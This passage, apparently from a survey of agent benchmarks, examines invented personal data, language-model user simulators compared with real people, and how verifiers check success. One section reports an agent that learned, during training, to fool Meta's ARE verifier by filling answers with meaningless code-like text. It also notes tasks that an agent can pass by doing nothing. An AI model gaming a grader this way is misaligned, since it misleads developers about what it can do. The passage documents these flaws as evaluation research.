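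The show's eight years of jokes and friendships gave the builders plenty of coherent material, but a model trained on text about *The Office* may be able to identify Pam as Michael's colleague before it opens any messages. No agent will start with that much information about a real user's colleagues. Michael is also the only user in the benchmark, and an agent may do better with his habits than with someone else's.

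### One purchase, several databases

Designers can make the original records match across apps when they create them, but records added while the agent works have to match too. This is harder if each app is a separate imitation.

Zoo (2026) runs ordinary server software on one closed network. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, by Grinstead, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, describes its linked services for email, identity, shopping, collaboration and web analytics. The project's software page, *The Zoo*, lists a working mail server, a login server, a webmail site and a shop from an earlier benchmark.

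Suppose an agent has to buy the water filter from a shop that doesn't recognize its browser, and the shop emails a six-digit code that is valid for ten minutes. (The case is invented, and the bank would have to be an addition, since Zoo's list of sites doesn't include one.)

| What happens | Where the state changes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to sign in | Login server | Stores a new code, unused, with an expiry time |
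| | Mail server | Adds an unread message with the same code |
| Agent opens the message | Mail server | Marks the message as read |
| Agent enters the code | Login server | Marks the code as used and opens a session |
| Agent pays £24.99 | Shop | Adds an order, empties the basket, reduces stock from 40 to 39 |
| | Bank | Adds a £24.99 charge and lowers the balance |
| | Mail server | Adds a receipt with the order number and the price |
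| Throughout | Analytics | Logs the pages visited and the sale |

The same login code has to be in two databases, because the login server would reject a code that a language model had made up for an email, even if both looked believable. The price has to match in three places. The clock also has to run, because the code would never expire on a site where the date never changed.

The tester also has to reset every service together. If the tester resets the shop but not the mail server, the next agent will find the previous agent's code and receipt in the inbox. It might enter the old code, or reasonably conclude that someone has already bought the filter. Zoo's main databases return to their starting state when they restart, and the tester can inspect what each service has stored.

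MyPCBench also creates some links between accounts while the agent works. For example, an order in its food-delivery app adds a charge at the imitation bank and a confirmation in the mailbox.

The best argument for closed, linked worlds is that live benchmarks mostly avoid tasks that depend on a user's accounts or personal information. Zhang and colleagues excluded sites that ask for a phone code from ClawBench, and Jang and colleagues note that live tests generally can't use sites that need a login or personal information. A personal assistant would spend much of its time on those sites.

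### Real requests, invented files

Designers can't publish people's mailboxes, but they can study what people ask assistants to do. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks for *ShellBench* from 10,456,576 anonymized requests to personal assistants, from users who had agreed to share them.

1. Software grouped similar requests together.
2. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups, kept the 233 groups that made sense, and wrote a short scenario for each.
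3. Developers took a scenario and invented a workspace to go with it, including emails, receipts, chat logs, spreadsheets and some simulated apps.
4. Two people accepted or rejected each workspace. The developer then wrote the task, and two senior reviewers both had to approve it.

ShellBench is less closely linked to real use than the figure of 10 million requests suggests. GPT-6.1 Sol read at most 25,000 of them, or about 0.24%, and the researchers kept only the largest groups, which excluded unusual requests that only one person made. The scenarios came from users but the files came from developers, so ShellBench is better evidence about what people ask for than about what their inboxes contain.

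The requests also seem to have been changed from the originals. In 77 of the 100 tasks, the user asks which files the agent relied on. This makes the answer easier to check, but users seem unlikely to ask for sources in three-quarters of their ordinary requests to an assistant. Outsiders can't confirm this because the original requests are private.

ShellBench's workspaces are large, with a median of 188 files in the 90 tasks that a model grades. Most tasks also contain a complication, such as an outdated record or two similar accounts (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). The November version covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, and a December revision covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in both, with 62.5%.

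In the December results, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety check, such as a rule against revealing private details. Of the attempts that got everything else right, 11.2% failed at least one. The true figures may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures they rechecked.

### How much the planted mess matters

ShellBench's dinner task is deliberately messy. The user, Zainab, wants one restaurant for four people that evening, and the agent has 180 files to search. A web page saved in May shows Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it has closed for a private party. Baan Thai has a free table at its Battersea branch, but not at the nearer one in Bloomsbury. One friend can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame.

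The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, so the stale page and the confusing branches rarely misled them. Only 220 attempts passed, though, mostly because 518 failed solely for not naming all the files behind the decision. Zainab had asked for the files, but the agents still chose the right restaurant in those 518 attempts.

Conflicting records caused more errors in a task about freight charges, where 340 of 846 attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or a payment that included the next month's charges. An agent could not break this rule just by leaving something out. Another task has two people called Meera, much like the two Mayas in the filter errand. In that task, 74 attempts failed a check on choosing the right Meera and keeping a client's details from the other, although some of them may have failed only because they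 omitted the name.

An environment without such conflicts would therefore hide some serious mistakes. *ClawForge* (2026), a system for generating tests of agents that work through typed commands, similarly criticizes most interactive benchmarks for starting each task from a clean state.

### What invented mail is likely to lack

The most obvious omission is unwanted mail. In Gaia2, every generated inbox email comes from one of the owner's contacts, and the instructions tell the model to think of a valid reason for writing. Real inboxes are full of newsletters, delivery notices and automatic replies, many sent for no reason the recipient would recognize. Gaia2's noise split adds irrelevant emails during a run, but the inbox still lacks years of accumulated clutter.

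The invented conversations are also too orderly. Meta's team asked for chats of at least ten messages that alternate between the participants. Real people often send several messages in a row, reply to only some of them, and settle the rest by phone. An agent that has learned to find the answer in the next message may do worse when the answer comes weeks later in another thread, or when nobody wrote it down.

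ShellBench's contradictions are more lifelike, but they often come with an explanation. Marlowe Bistro apologizes by email for the confusing old listing and says the May page is out of date. Baan Thai emails to explain which branch has the table. A real restaurant would more likely say nothing, and Zainab would discover the problem when she arrived. Some contradictions in a real inbox can only be settled by calling someone. Designers still have a good reason to include these explanations, because a task needs one answer that reviewers can defend.

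Private shorthand is difficult to invent for the same reason. One of Zainab's friends asks to keep the meal at "our usual spend", which is natural, but the workspace contains a spreadsheet of the group's dinners with "usual spend" in its file name. Most friends have no such file, so an agent would have to work out the amount from bank records or guess. MyPCBench comes closer to this by asking, for example, what Michael usually tips on food deliveries, which the agent has to infer from his orders. Only 11 of its 184 tasks are of this kind.

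The mistakes in real requests are informative, but designers tend to remove them. A user may ask for the email from Maria about the boiler when it was from Marta and about the radiator. Jang and colleagues based their tasks on requests from an online community, then changed the names to fit Michael's records and checked that everything the tasks mention exists.

Each of these omissions probably makes the agent's work easier, but real data could be easier to work with in other ways. A real user's contacts have stable relationships and consistent histories without a designer having to create them, and a real photo is usually stored somewhere. An agent that fails in Gaia2 because two apps hold conflicting information about who someone is might have succeeded on a real phone.

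Gaia2, MyPCBench and ShellBench score agents only on invented data, so their results can't show whether agents do better or worse on real data, or by how much. A tester could measure the difference by asking volunteers for copies of their mailboxes, building invented ones of the same size, and giving an agent the same kinds of question in both.

An easier check would be to compare the text of invented emails with that of real ones. In 2003, a US regulator made public about half a million emails from around 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Designers could compare how long the threads run, how many messages get no answer, and how often people refer to things without explaining them. The collection is old and mostly about work, and it has no linked shop or bank accounts, so it would be a better guide to how people write than to what a personal assistant would find today.

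## Whether a language model can play the user

An invented mailbox holds only messages that people have already written, but an agent also has to handle new replies, which depend on what it asks. A tester can't prepare every answer in advance, which is the weakness of Gaia2's scripted replies. Recorded conversations have the same problem, because the recorded answers stop making sense once a new agent asks something the old one didn't.

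Most testers therefore have a language model play the user. It can answer any question, costs a few cents per conversation, and carries nothing over from one run to the next. Two research groups have tested how closely such a model resembles a person by replacing it with people and keeping the rest of the test the same.

### How τ-bench supplies a customer

Both groups used τ-bench, a customer-service test that first appeared in June 2024. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). The agent works for the company, and each party sees different information.

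| Party | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Simulated customer | A hidden instruction and the conversation |
| Agent | The company's written policy, the conversation, and records it looks up with its tools |
| Verifier | The final database and the agent's messages |

In one task, the model plays a customer called Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to hear both amounts. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and very brief. The agent has to find her order, notice that the policy allows only one of the two, work out the savings and return the bottle. The run passes if that return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64".

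This check only works if each task has a single correct ending. If an instruction doesn't mention a payment method, the simulated customer may choose a card in one run and a voucher in the next, and the database will differ. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to find such gaps, then closed them. As a result, the simulated customers have a preference about everything that affects the outcome, whereas real customers often don't.

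### What the successors changed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds telecom tasks in which the simulated customer has an imitation phone, with 30 tools for actions such as checking the signal or turning off airplane mode. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through the repair. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when guiding the customer than when it controlled everything itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Some customers also have a persona, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms.

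Later versions changed other parts. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the agent has to search a collection of documents for the procedures it needs. *J-tau* (2026) rebuilds the test in Japanese, because earlier translations relied mainly on machine translation and produced unnatural conversations. In *τ-Voice* (2026), the customer speaks instead of typing. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. Nobody has yet checked the simulated callers against real ones.

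*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) asks an agent to build a customer-service agent for a simulated client, and its designers say they "trade realism for control by design". Every rule the agent needs is in a document or known to the client, and the documents never contradict each other. The client is a single model whose requirements stay fixed, whereas a real project may involve several people who disagree.

### How often the simulator spoils the test

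A simulated customer can also make a task impossible, for example by asking for something the instruction rules out. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Yao and colleagues tried four ways of running the simulator, read 50 failed airline conversations for each, and attributed only one or two failures in each set to the simulated customer.

Barres and colleagues had annotators look for the simulator's mistakes in 100 airline and 50 shop conversations. The annotators found at least one mistake in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the shop conversations. Mistakes serious enough to prevent success appeared in 13% of all the airline conversations and 12% of all the shop conversations. The agent, GPT-4.1, failed about 44% of airline tasks and 26% of shop tasks. If the annotated conversations were typical, the simulator's mistakes prevented success in roughly 30% of the failed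 airline runs and nearly half of the failed shop runs.

The simulated telecom customers made mistakes in only 16% of conversations. Barres and colleagues credit the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and supplies the facts. The model can look up whether airplane mode is on, for example, instead of making up an answer.

### 451 people in the customer's place

A simulator that follows its instructions may still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports a study in which 451 people in the United States played the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups covered every task, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and each participant rated the agent afterwards. Thirty-one models then played the customer in the same tasks.

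They summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, or USI, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)] / 6

D1 to D4 score four kinds of behaviour. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success with simulated customers and its success with real ones, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. MAE is the average gap between the model's ratings of the agent and people's ratings.

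Each behaviour score is the average of the scores on several simple measures. If a measure is M for the model and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, so the politeness score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, which is roughly the highest score a simulator could be expected to reach. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2026.

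### Four differences in behaviour

| Behaviour | Measure | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style (D1) | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Style (D1) | Turns with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Clarification (D3) | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | Turns that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The remaining difference, D2, concerns when customers give information. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two turns, compared with 32% for people.

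A task about returning an air purifier shows several of these differences. When asked for a name, postcode and order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", then a username when that failed, and later said they weren't sure which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same name and postcode in a full sentence and said it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns, and GPT-4o needed three.

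The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker than the rest because Zhou and colleagues counted words like "instead" and "unacceptable" in every turn, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Their examples still suggest a real difference. When an agent opened the wrong booking, the person repeated "wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and asked for help.

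These habits should make the agent's job easier, and its scores are consistent with that. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It scored higher with most general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

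The index is a poor guide to which simulator gives the right agent score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest USI scores, 60.3, but its ECE of 0.081 equals the ECE between two groups of people. GPT-5.1 has a higher USI, 73.5, but its ECE is about twice as large, at 0.172. Style accounts for about two-fifths of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall against people. One style measure is how often the customer uses dashes, which reveal that a model is writing but are unlikely to help an agent find an order.

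Asking a simulator to act more human doesn't reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite and gave less information up front, which brought it closer to how people behave. But it also hedged about twice as often as people did, and its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### When the customer and the database disagree

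Participants also said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check is therefore a poor indicator of whether a particular customer was satisfied.

That doesn't show the check was wrong each time. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy even though the agent returned the wrong item. Some unhappy customers had asked for something the policy forbids. Of the conversations in which people said policy had blocked their request, 81% passed, because the agent was right to refuse.

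The two measures give similar overall results. The pass rate is 63.6%, and people's verdicts work out to a success rate of about 68%. A developer who looked only at these averages would miss how often the two measures disagree on individual conversations.

Model ratings are no substitute for human ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did, on a scale with only three steps, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

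### Lost in Simulation

Two months earlier, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used only the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

In the first comparison, only the model playing the customer changed. Over three runs of all 115 tasks, the agent's average success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of about nine points could easily determine which of two agents looks better if their developers tested them with different simulators.

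For the comparison with people, they sorted tasks by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six levels from 0% to 100%. Its success rate with the simulator therefore averages 50% by design. With participants in the United States it averaged 45.2%, but the two averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where GPT-4o had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while on tasks at the 60% level it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

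The selection method may explain part of the first error. An agent that passes a task one time in five has about a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent could probably pass some of the "0%" tasks occasionally. Selection can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because GPT-4o's average on the full set is higher than 60%, and chance alone would tend to raise the score on a repeat run. With three tasks per level, though, one unusual task makes a large difference.

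The agent also served some speakers of English better than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White participants who speak Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black participants who speak African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), although one of those groups had only 22 members. Among younger participants, the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

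The study doesn't establish why this happened, but one clue is that the agent more often chose the right action and filled in the wrong details for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2% for the other group). A test with one simulated customer would miss this difference, and its score would be too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English and about right for the other group.

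### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that simulated customers were much more polite than people and that an agent's score depended on which model played the customer. Zhou and colleagues found simulators too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators and people used similar numbers of words and turns. Seshadri and colleagues also found that telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for the groups it had represented worst.

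The studies differ more on the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues report that simulators mostly inflate success, while Seshadri and colleagues find that they inflate it on some tasks and deflate it on others. Both could be right. GPT-4o passes about two-thirds of the full set of shop tasks, so tasks on which every simulated run fails must be fairly rare in that set. Seshadri and colleagues gave those tasks more influence by weighting every difficulty level equally. The studies also used different agents.

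Neither human baseline quite matches real use, because the participants were acting. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer for 62.2% and 40.0% of the failures respectively. People playing customers may make agents look worse than real customers would, because someone who wants their own money back is less likely to forget half the request than someone reading it from a screen. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues used a model to discard conversations with poor role-play, and in a trial it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher would have kept. This filtering may have removed some of the abrupt or careless behaviour that simulators lack.

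### An angry customer on demand

Testers often want to simulate a particular kind of customer, such as an angry one, to see whether an agent can calm them down. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a tester guarantees that the customer will get angry, the tester can't also learn whether the agent would have prevented it.

They illustrate the problem with a shopping assistant, and the same numbers work for an angry customer. Suppose a company's old agent gave a helpful answer half the time. Customers got angry after 20% of the helpful answers and 80% of the unhelpful ones, so half the conversations ended in anger. The company labels each old conversation "ended angry" or "ended calm" and trains a model to imitate the customer in a conversation with a given label. It then uses that model to test a new agent that is always helpful. If the model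 follows its instructions perfectly, the results are as follows.

| Customer | Angry with the old agent | Angry with the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 50% | 20% |
| Model, with labels in the same mix as the old records | 50% | 50% |
| Model, always labelled "ended angry" | 100% | 100% |
| Model that gets angry after 20% of helpful and 80% of unhelpful answers | 50% | 20% |

The second and third rows show none of the new agent's improvement. The label reflects what the old agent did, even though it seems to describe only the customer. In 80% of the conversations that ended in anger, the old agent had been unhelpful (0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5). The model has learned how customers behave in those conversations, and it behaves that way even when the new agent has done nothing wrong.

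Longer conversations make the mismatch worse. To correct for it, a tester would have to weight each simulated conversation by how much more or less likely it would be with real customers. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if each turn adds a mismatch of at least η, the variance of those weights is at least (1 + η)^T − 1 after T turns. With η = 0.125, this lower bound is about 2.2 after ten turns, and a few heavily weighted conversations start to dominate the average. A more fluent model wouldn't help, because the problem comes from the label.

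The solution is to decide the customer's personality and reactions in advance, and let their anger depend on how the agent behaves. Tennenholtz and colleagues tried this by simulating 500 conversations with each of four shoe-shopping assistants. The table shows how often the customer became frustrated.

| Assistant | Real people | Told to end frustrated | Told to have little patience |
|---|---|---|---|
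| Long-winded expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 38.6% |
| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% |

Simulated customers told to end frustrated did so about equally often with all four assistants. With impatient customers, the rates differed clearly between assistants and followed the same order as with real people, although the real percentages differ only slightly. There is no comparable group of real impatient people, so nobody knows whether 38.6% is realistic. The tester also gives up some control, and would have to simulate about a thousand conversations to collect 100 angry customers for the sympathetic listener.

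τ-bench mostly meets this standard, because it fixes traits such as "sad" and "very brief" before the agent says anything. The risk is greater when a designer builds a simulated customer from the record of a real conversation, because the designer may treat a customer's anger at a bad agent as a personality trait.

### Cheap, repeatable, and good enough to rank agents?

People are too slow for much of this testing. Seshadri and colleagues allowed people 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, the 10,140 conversations that Thinkingbox runs for each model would take people about 1,600 hours. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer costs about six cents per task. A person who has done a task once also remembers it, so nobody could repeat it 20 times as if it were new.

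Simulated users could still rank agents correctly even if they inflate scores. The two τ-bench studies can't settle this, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but they used only simulated customers and compared the rankings of the simulators, not of the agents.

Evidence from two other kinds of work, maths tutoring and document writing, is mildly encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares the ratings that real and simulated users give AI assistants on these tasks. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that specially trained simulators gave ratings closer to people's than prompted models did on SimulatorArena's 909 human conversations.

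Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. (This is a different Zhou.) They used six simulators to replay 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The simulator that behaved most like the original users was not the best at reproducing the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions. This supports the defence, since a simulator apparently doesn't have to be the most lifelike to rank agents well. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both the real and the simulated reactions. If it consistently mislabels the reactions of some agents' users, the two rankings will agree more than they should.

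In the same study, the researchers planted ten faults in simulated users, such as changing their goal or telling them to approve broken work. One fault made the user excuse a chosen agent's mistakes, which changed the agents' scores and ranks, and none of the four earlier sets of quality measures they tried detected it. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults, while the researchers' own measures detected all ten. This comparison put the index at a disadvantage, because it is a single number, while a set of measures counted as detecting a fault if any one of them did. But an index that compares averages can easily miss a simulated user that writes like a person but pursues the wrong goal.

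Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that testers use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. For a personal assistant, those tasks would need to include people like Maya, who has her own plans for Thursday and no particular reason to reply. The simulated people in all these studies are the agent's own users, who want the task done and know what it is.

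## Whether success can be checked when the environment is messy

Suppose the user drops the words "by chat" from the filter errand, and the shop sells four suitable filters under £30. The agent can order any of the four, reach Maya by chat or by email, and attach the receipt or forward it. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 acceptable endings, not counting differences in how the messages are worded or in what should happen if a filter sells out. If the tester adds a second shop or a text-message app, the number grows, and it will include endings that nobody thought to list.

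REAL and Thinkingbox avoid this problem by allowing only one ending per task and comparing the stored data with it. ClawBench allows many endings and uses a model to judge the recording. Meta's ARE combines exact comparison with a model's judgement. A benchmark from late 2026 sets criteria for a good answer without specifying the answer itself.

### How ARE checks a run

In *ARE*, the annotator who writes a scenario also records the smallest set of write actions that completes it, and which of them depend on others. After the run, the verifier compares the agent's write actions with this list. It ignores read actions because an agent can look things up in many ways and still do the right thing.

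1. The verifier counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts have to match the annotator's exactly, so an agent that sends Maya two messages instead of one fails here.
2. It sorts the annotator's actions so that each one comes after those it depends on. Then it looks for an unused agent action, made with the same tool, to match each one.
3. Some details have to be identical, such as the ID of the email that the agent is answering.
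4. For free text, such as the body of a message, a language model sees the user's request and both versions and decides whether they are equivalent. It has guidelines for each tool, for example on how to treat email signatures.
5. The verifier checks the order. The agent may ask Maya about Thursday before or after buying the filter, but it can't email the receipt before there is an order.
6. If the annotator set a delay, the verifier measures it from the earlier action that the agent actually took, and allows the 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late described above.

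The run passes if every action on the list has a match.

This is stricter than comparing final states. If an agent puts an event in the wrong place in the calendar, deletes it and then adds it correctly, the final calendar is right, but the run fails because of the extra actions. Meta's team wants to distinguish such a run from one that was right the first time, partly for safety. That seems right for messages, since someone who reads a message sent to them by mistake can't unread it, but it is harsh for a calendar entry that nobody else saw.

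*SABER* (2025) offers some support for concentrating on write actions. In τ-bench runs by three models, each additional deviation in write actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and 87% to 96% on retail tasks. Some of this effect follows from how τ-bench defines success, because a wrong write action usually leaves the database in the wrong state.

### How a lenient judge distorts scores

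Meta's team tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled with the correct verdict. For comparison, the team gave a model all of the agent's actions and all of the criteria in one prompt and asked for a verdict. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Model judging alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

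Precision is the share of reported passes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that get a pass. So for a given number of real successes:

reported passes = real successes × recall / precision

If 100 runs really succeeded, ARE's verifier would count about 96 successes (100 × 0.95 / 0.99), while the model alone would count about 157 (100 × 0.83 / 0.53). Of those 157, 83 would be real successes and 74 would be failures.

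The inflation is worse for weak agents because they fail more often, so the judge has more failures it can pass by mistake. The published figures imply that about a third of the 450 runs were real successes, and that the model alone passed roughly 35% of the failures. If those error rates held for other agents, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would score about 40% and one with a true rate of 60% would score about 64%, which would shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 24.

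Changing the model inside ARE's verifier matters much less. Meta's team had tuned the prompts for Llama, but when Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 compared the free text, precision was still 0.98 and recall was 0.89. At those rates, the verifier would report about 91 successes for every 100 real ones. So most of the improvement over a model judging alone seems to come from giving the model a small, specific question.

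The labels record what the verifier should have decided, given the annotator's solution. The test is good evidence that the verifier applies its rules correctly, but weaker evidence that a user would agree with those rules.

### One correct set of actions

ARE's verifier can be this accurate because each scenario has only one correct set of write actions. If the annotator's solution sends a message through the Chats app and the agent sends it through the Messages app, the run fails, even if the text and recipient are the same.

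Annotators therefore have to word requests so that only one result is right. In one Gaia2 task, the user asks which city most of their friends live in, defines a friend as any contact they have chatted with one-to-one at least once, and tells the agent to give the alphabetically first city if there is a tie. Most people would ask the question more loosely and be content to hear that two cities were tied.

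The rest of the phone can stay messy with almost no effect on how hard success is to check. Failing tools and irrelevant emails don't change which write actions are correct, so Froger and colleagues could add noise to existing scenarios, or replace the apps with other agents, without writing new solutions. Vague user wishes make checking much harder, because each one multiplies the number of outcomes the verifier would have to accept.

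### An agent that learned to fool the verifier

Developers can also use a verifier to train agents, by rewarding each run that passes. When Meta's team did this with an early version of its verifier, the agent learned to exploit a flaw. On search tasks, where the only write action is the final answer to the user, the agent filled that answer with increasingly complicated text that resembled computer code and contained no useful information. The text overwhelmed the model that compares answers, and the model passed it.

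Meta's team added another model-based check, which looks at the general style of the agent's messages regardless of the task. This stopped the exploit in later experiments.

The 450 labelled runs came from agents based on various models, and presumably none of those agents had trained against the verifier. Precision of 0.99 on those runs is weak evidence that the verifier would be as precise with an agent that has had thousands of chances to discover which failed runs it accepts. The same caution applies to Thinkingbox, whose builders have also used its verdicts for training, although comparing databases gives an agent less to exploit than having a model read free text.

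### Faults in τ-bench and WebArena

Programs that check fixed answers can be wrong too. Zhu and colleagues audited ten agent benchmarks for task validity and outcome validity. Seven had faults in their tasks and seven in their scoring.

In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks are impossible, and an agent can pass them by doing nothing. An agent that did nothing would therefore score higher on the airline tasks than one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks are graded only by checking for certain text in the agent's messages, so an agent could pass them by pasting the whole database into the chat.

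*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) traces the disagreement between scoring by outcome and scoring by behaviour to tasks where the agent should refuse. A well-explained refusal leaves the database in the same state as no reply at all, so scoring by outcome cannot distinguish the two.

WebArena often accepts any answer that contains the right words, so an agent can pass by listing every plausible answer. A model judge also accepts an empty reply on some tasks that have no answer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

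The auditors found the opposite error in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser work. Its browser section relied on the layout of live websites, and 13 of its 46 tasks broke when those sites changed. The auditors estimated that this understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points, the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause.

### What the corrected versions changed

Princeton HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Its cleaned version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26. The faults include expected answers with the wrong passenger details, expected actions that the airline's own policy forbids, and requests to change flights on dates that have already passed.

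Models can help find such faults. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual reviews of the airline tasks with reviews by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read the transcript of a failed run, the policy and the answer key, then decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Because they review only failed runs, they can find tasks that are unfairly hard but not tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing.

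For the later τ³-Bench release, Barres and colleagues corrected tasks in the airline, shop and telecom domains, drawing heavily on an audit by Amazon. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks and objects that, in some of them, the maintainers rewrote the customer's instructions or the expected actions but left unclear passages in the policy unchanged. Two of the corrected tasks depend on the same unclear clause, yet the agent should allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other. The paper recommends clarifying the clause itself.

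That would make the tasks easier to score, but real company policies have unclear clauses too. A more realistic test could keep the clause and accept either reading, or require the agent to ask a manager.

In *J-tau*, the Japanese version of the test, counting empty and malformed replies as failures substantially lowers the scores of small models. Repairing faulty tasks raises the scores of strong models, which had been failing tasks that no agent could pass. The original faults had therefore narrowed the gap between the scores of weak and strong models, much as a lenient judge does.

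Two teams have corrected WebArena in opposite ways. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for computers and phones, reports fixing the labels of 71 tasks, including one that expected 24 orders where there were 21. The team also replaced text matching with five GPT-4.1 judges, who vote on whether an answer is right. The judges can accept harmless differences in wording, but the score then depends on a model.

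*WebArena Verified* removes the model judge. Its team audited all 812 tasks, stopped accepting answers just because they contained the right words, and checked the stored data for tasks that change something. On one agent, this cut false failures by about 11%, so the original checks had been rejecting some correct runs as well as accepting wrong ones. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, testers can now score a run from its recorded network traffic without running the sites.

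Here too, making success checkable makes the wording of requests less realistic. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that the team reworded tasks to produce data that a program can check, and put the required answer format into the instruction the agent sees. A user asking about last month's orders would not normally specify a data format.

Human reviewers can correct scores without changing the tasks. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers reread every failed run and overturn the verdict only if there is evidence, preferably in the stored data, that the agent met the requirements. The paper reports both the original and corrected scores. Because only failures are rechecked, the correction can raise a score but not lower it, as with Browser Use's rechecking on WebVoyager.

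### Fixing the criteria instead of the answer

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Huang cited earlier) tests agents on requests that have many good answers. Its 77 tasks use the live web, and one is to find a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. Many bags would do, and the list changes as shops change their prices. So at least three people agree in advance on the criteria an acceptable answer must meet, an average of 7.6 per task, and leave the choice of bag to the agent.

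They check the criteria in three ways:

- A program checks anything that can be settled from the submission itself, such as whether the costs of renting a flat add up.
- A model compares the agent's factual claims with the web pages it cited, fetched at the time of scoring.
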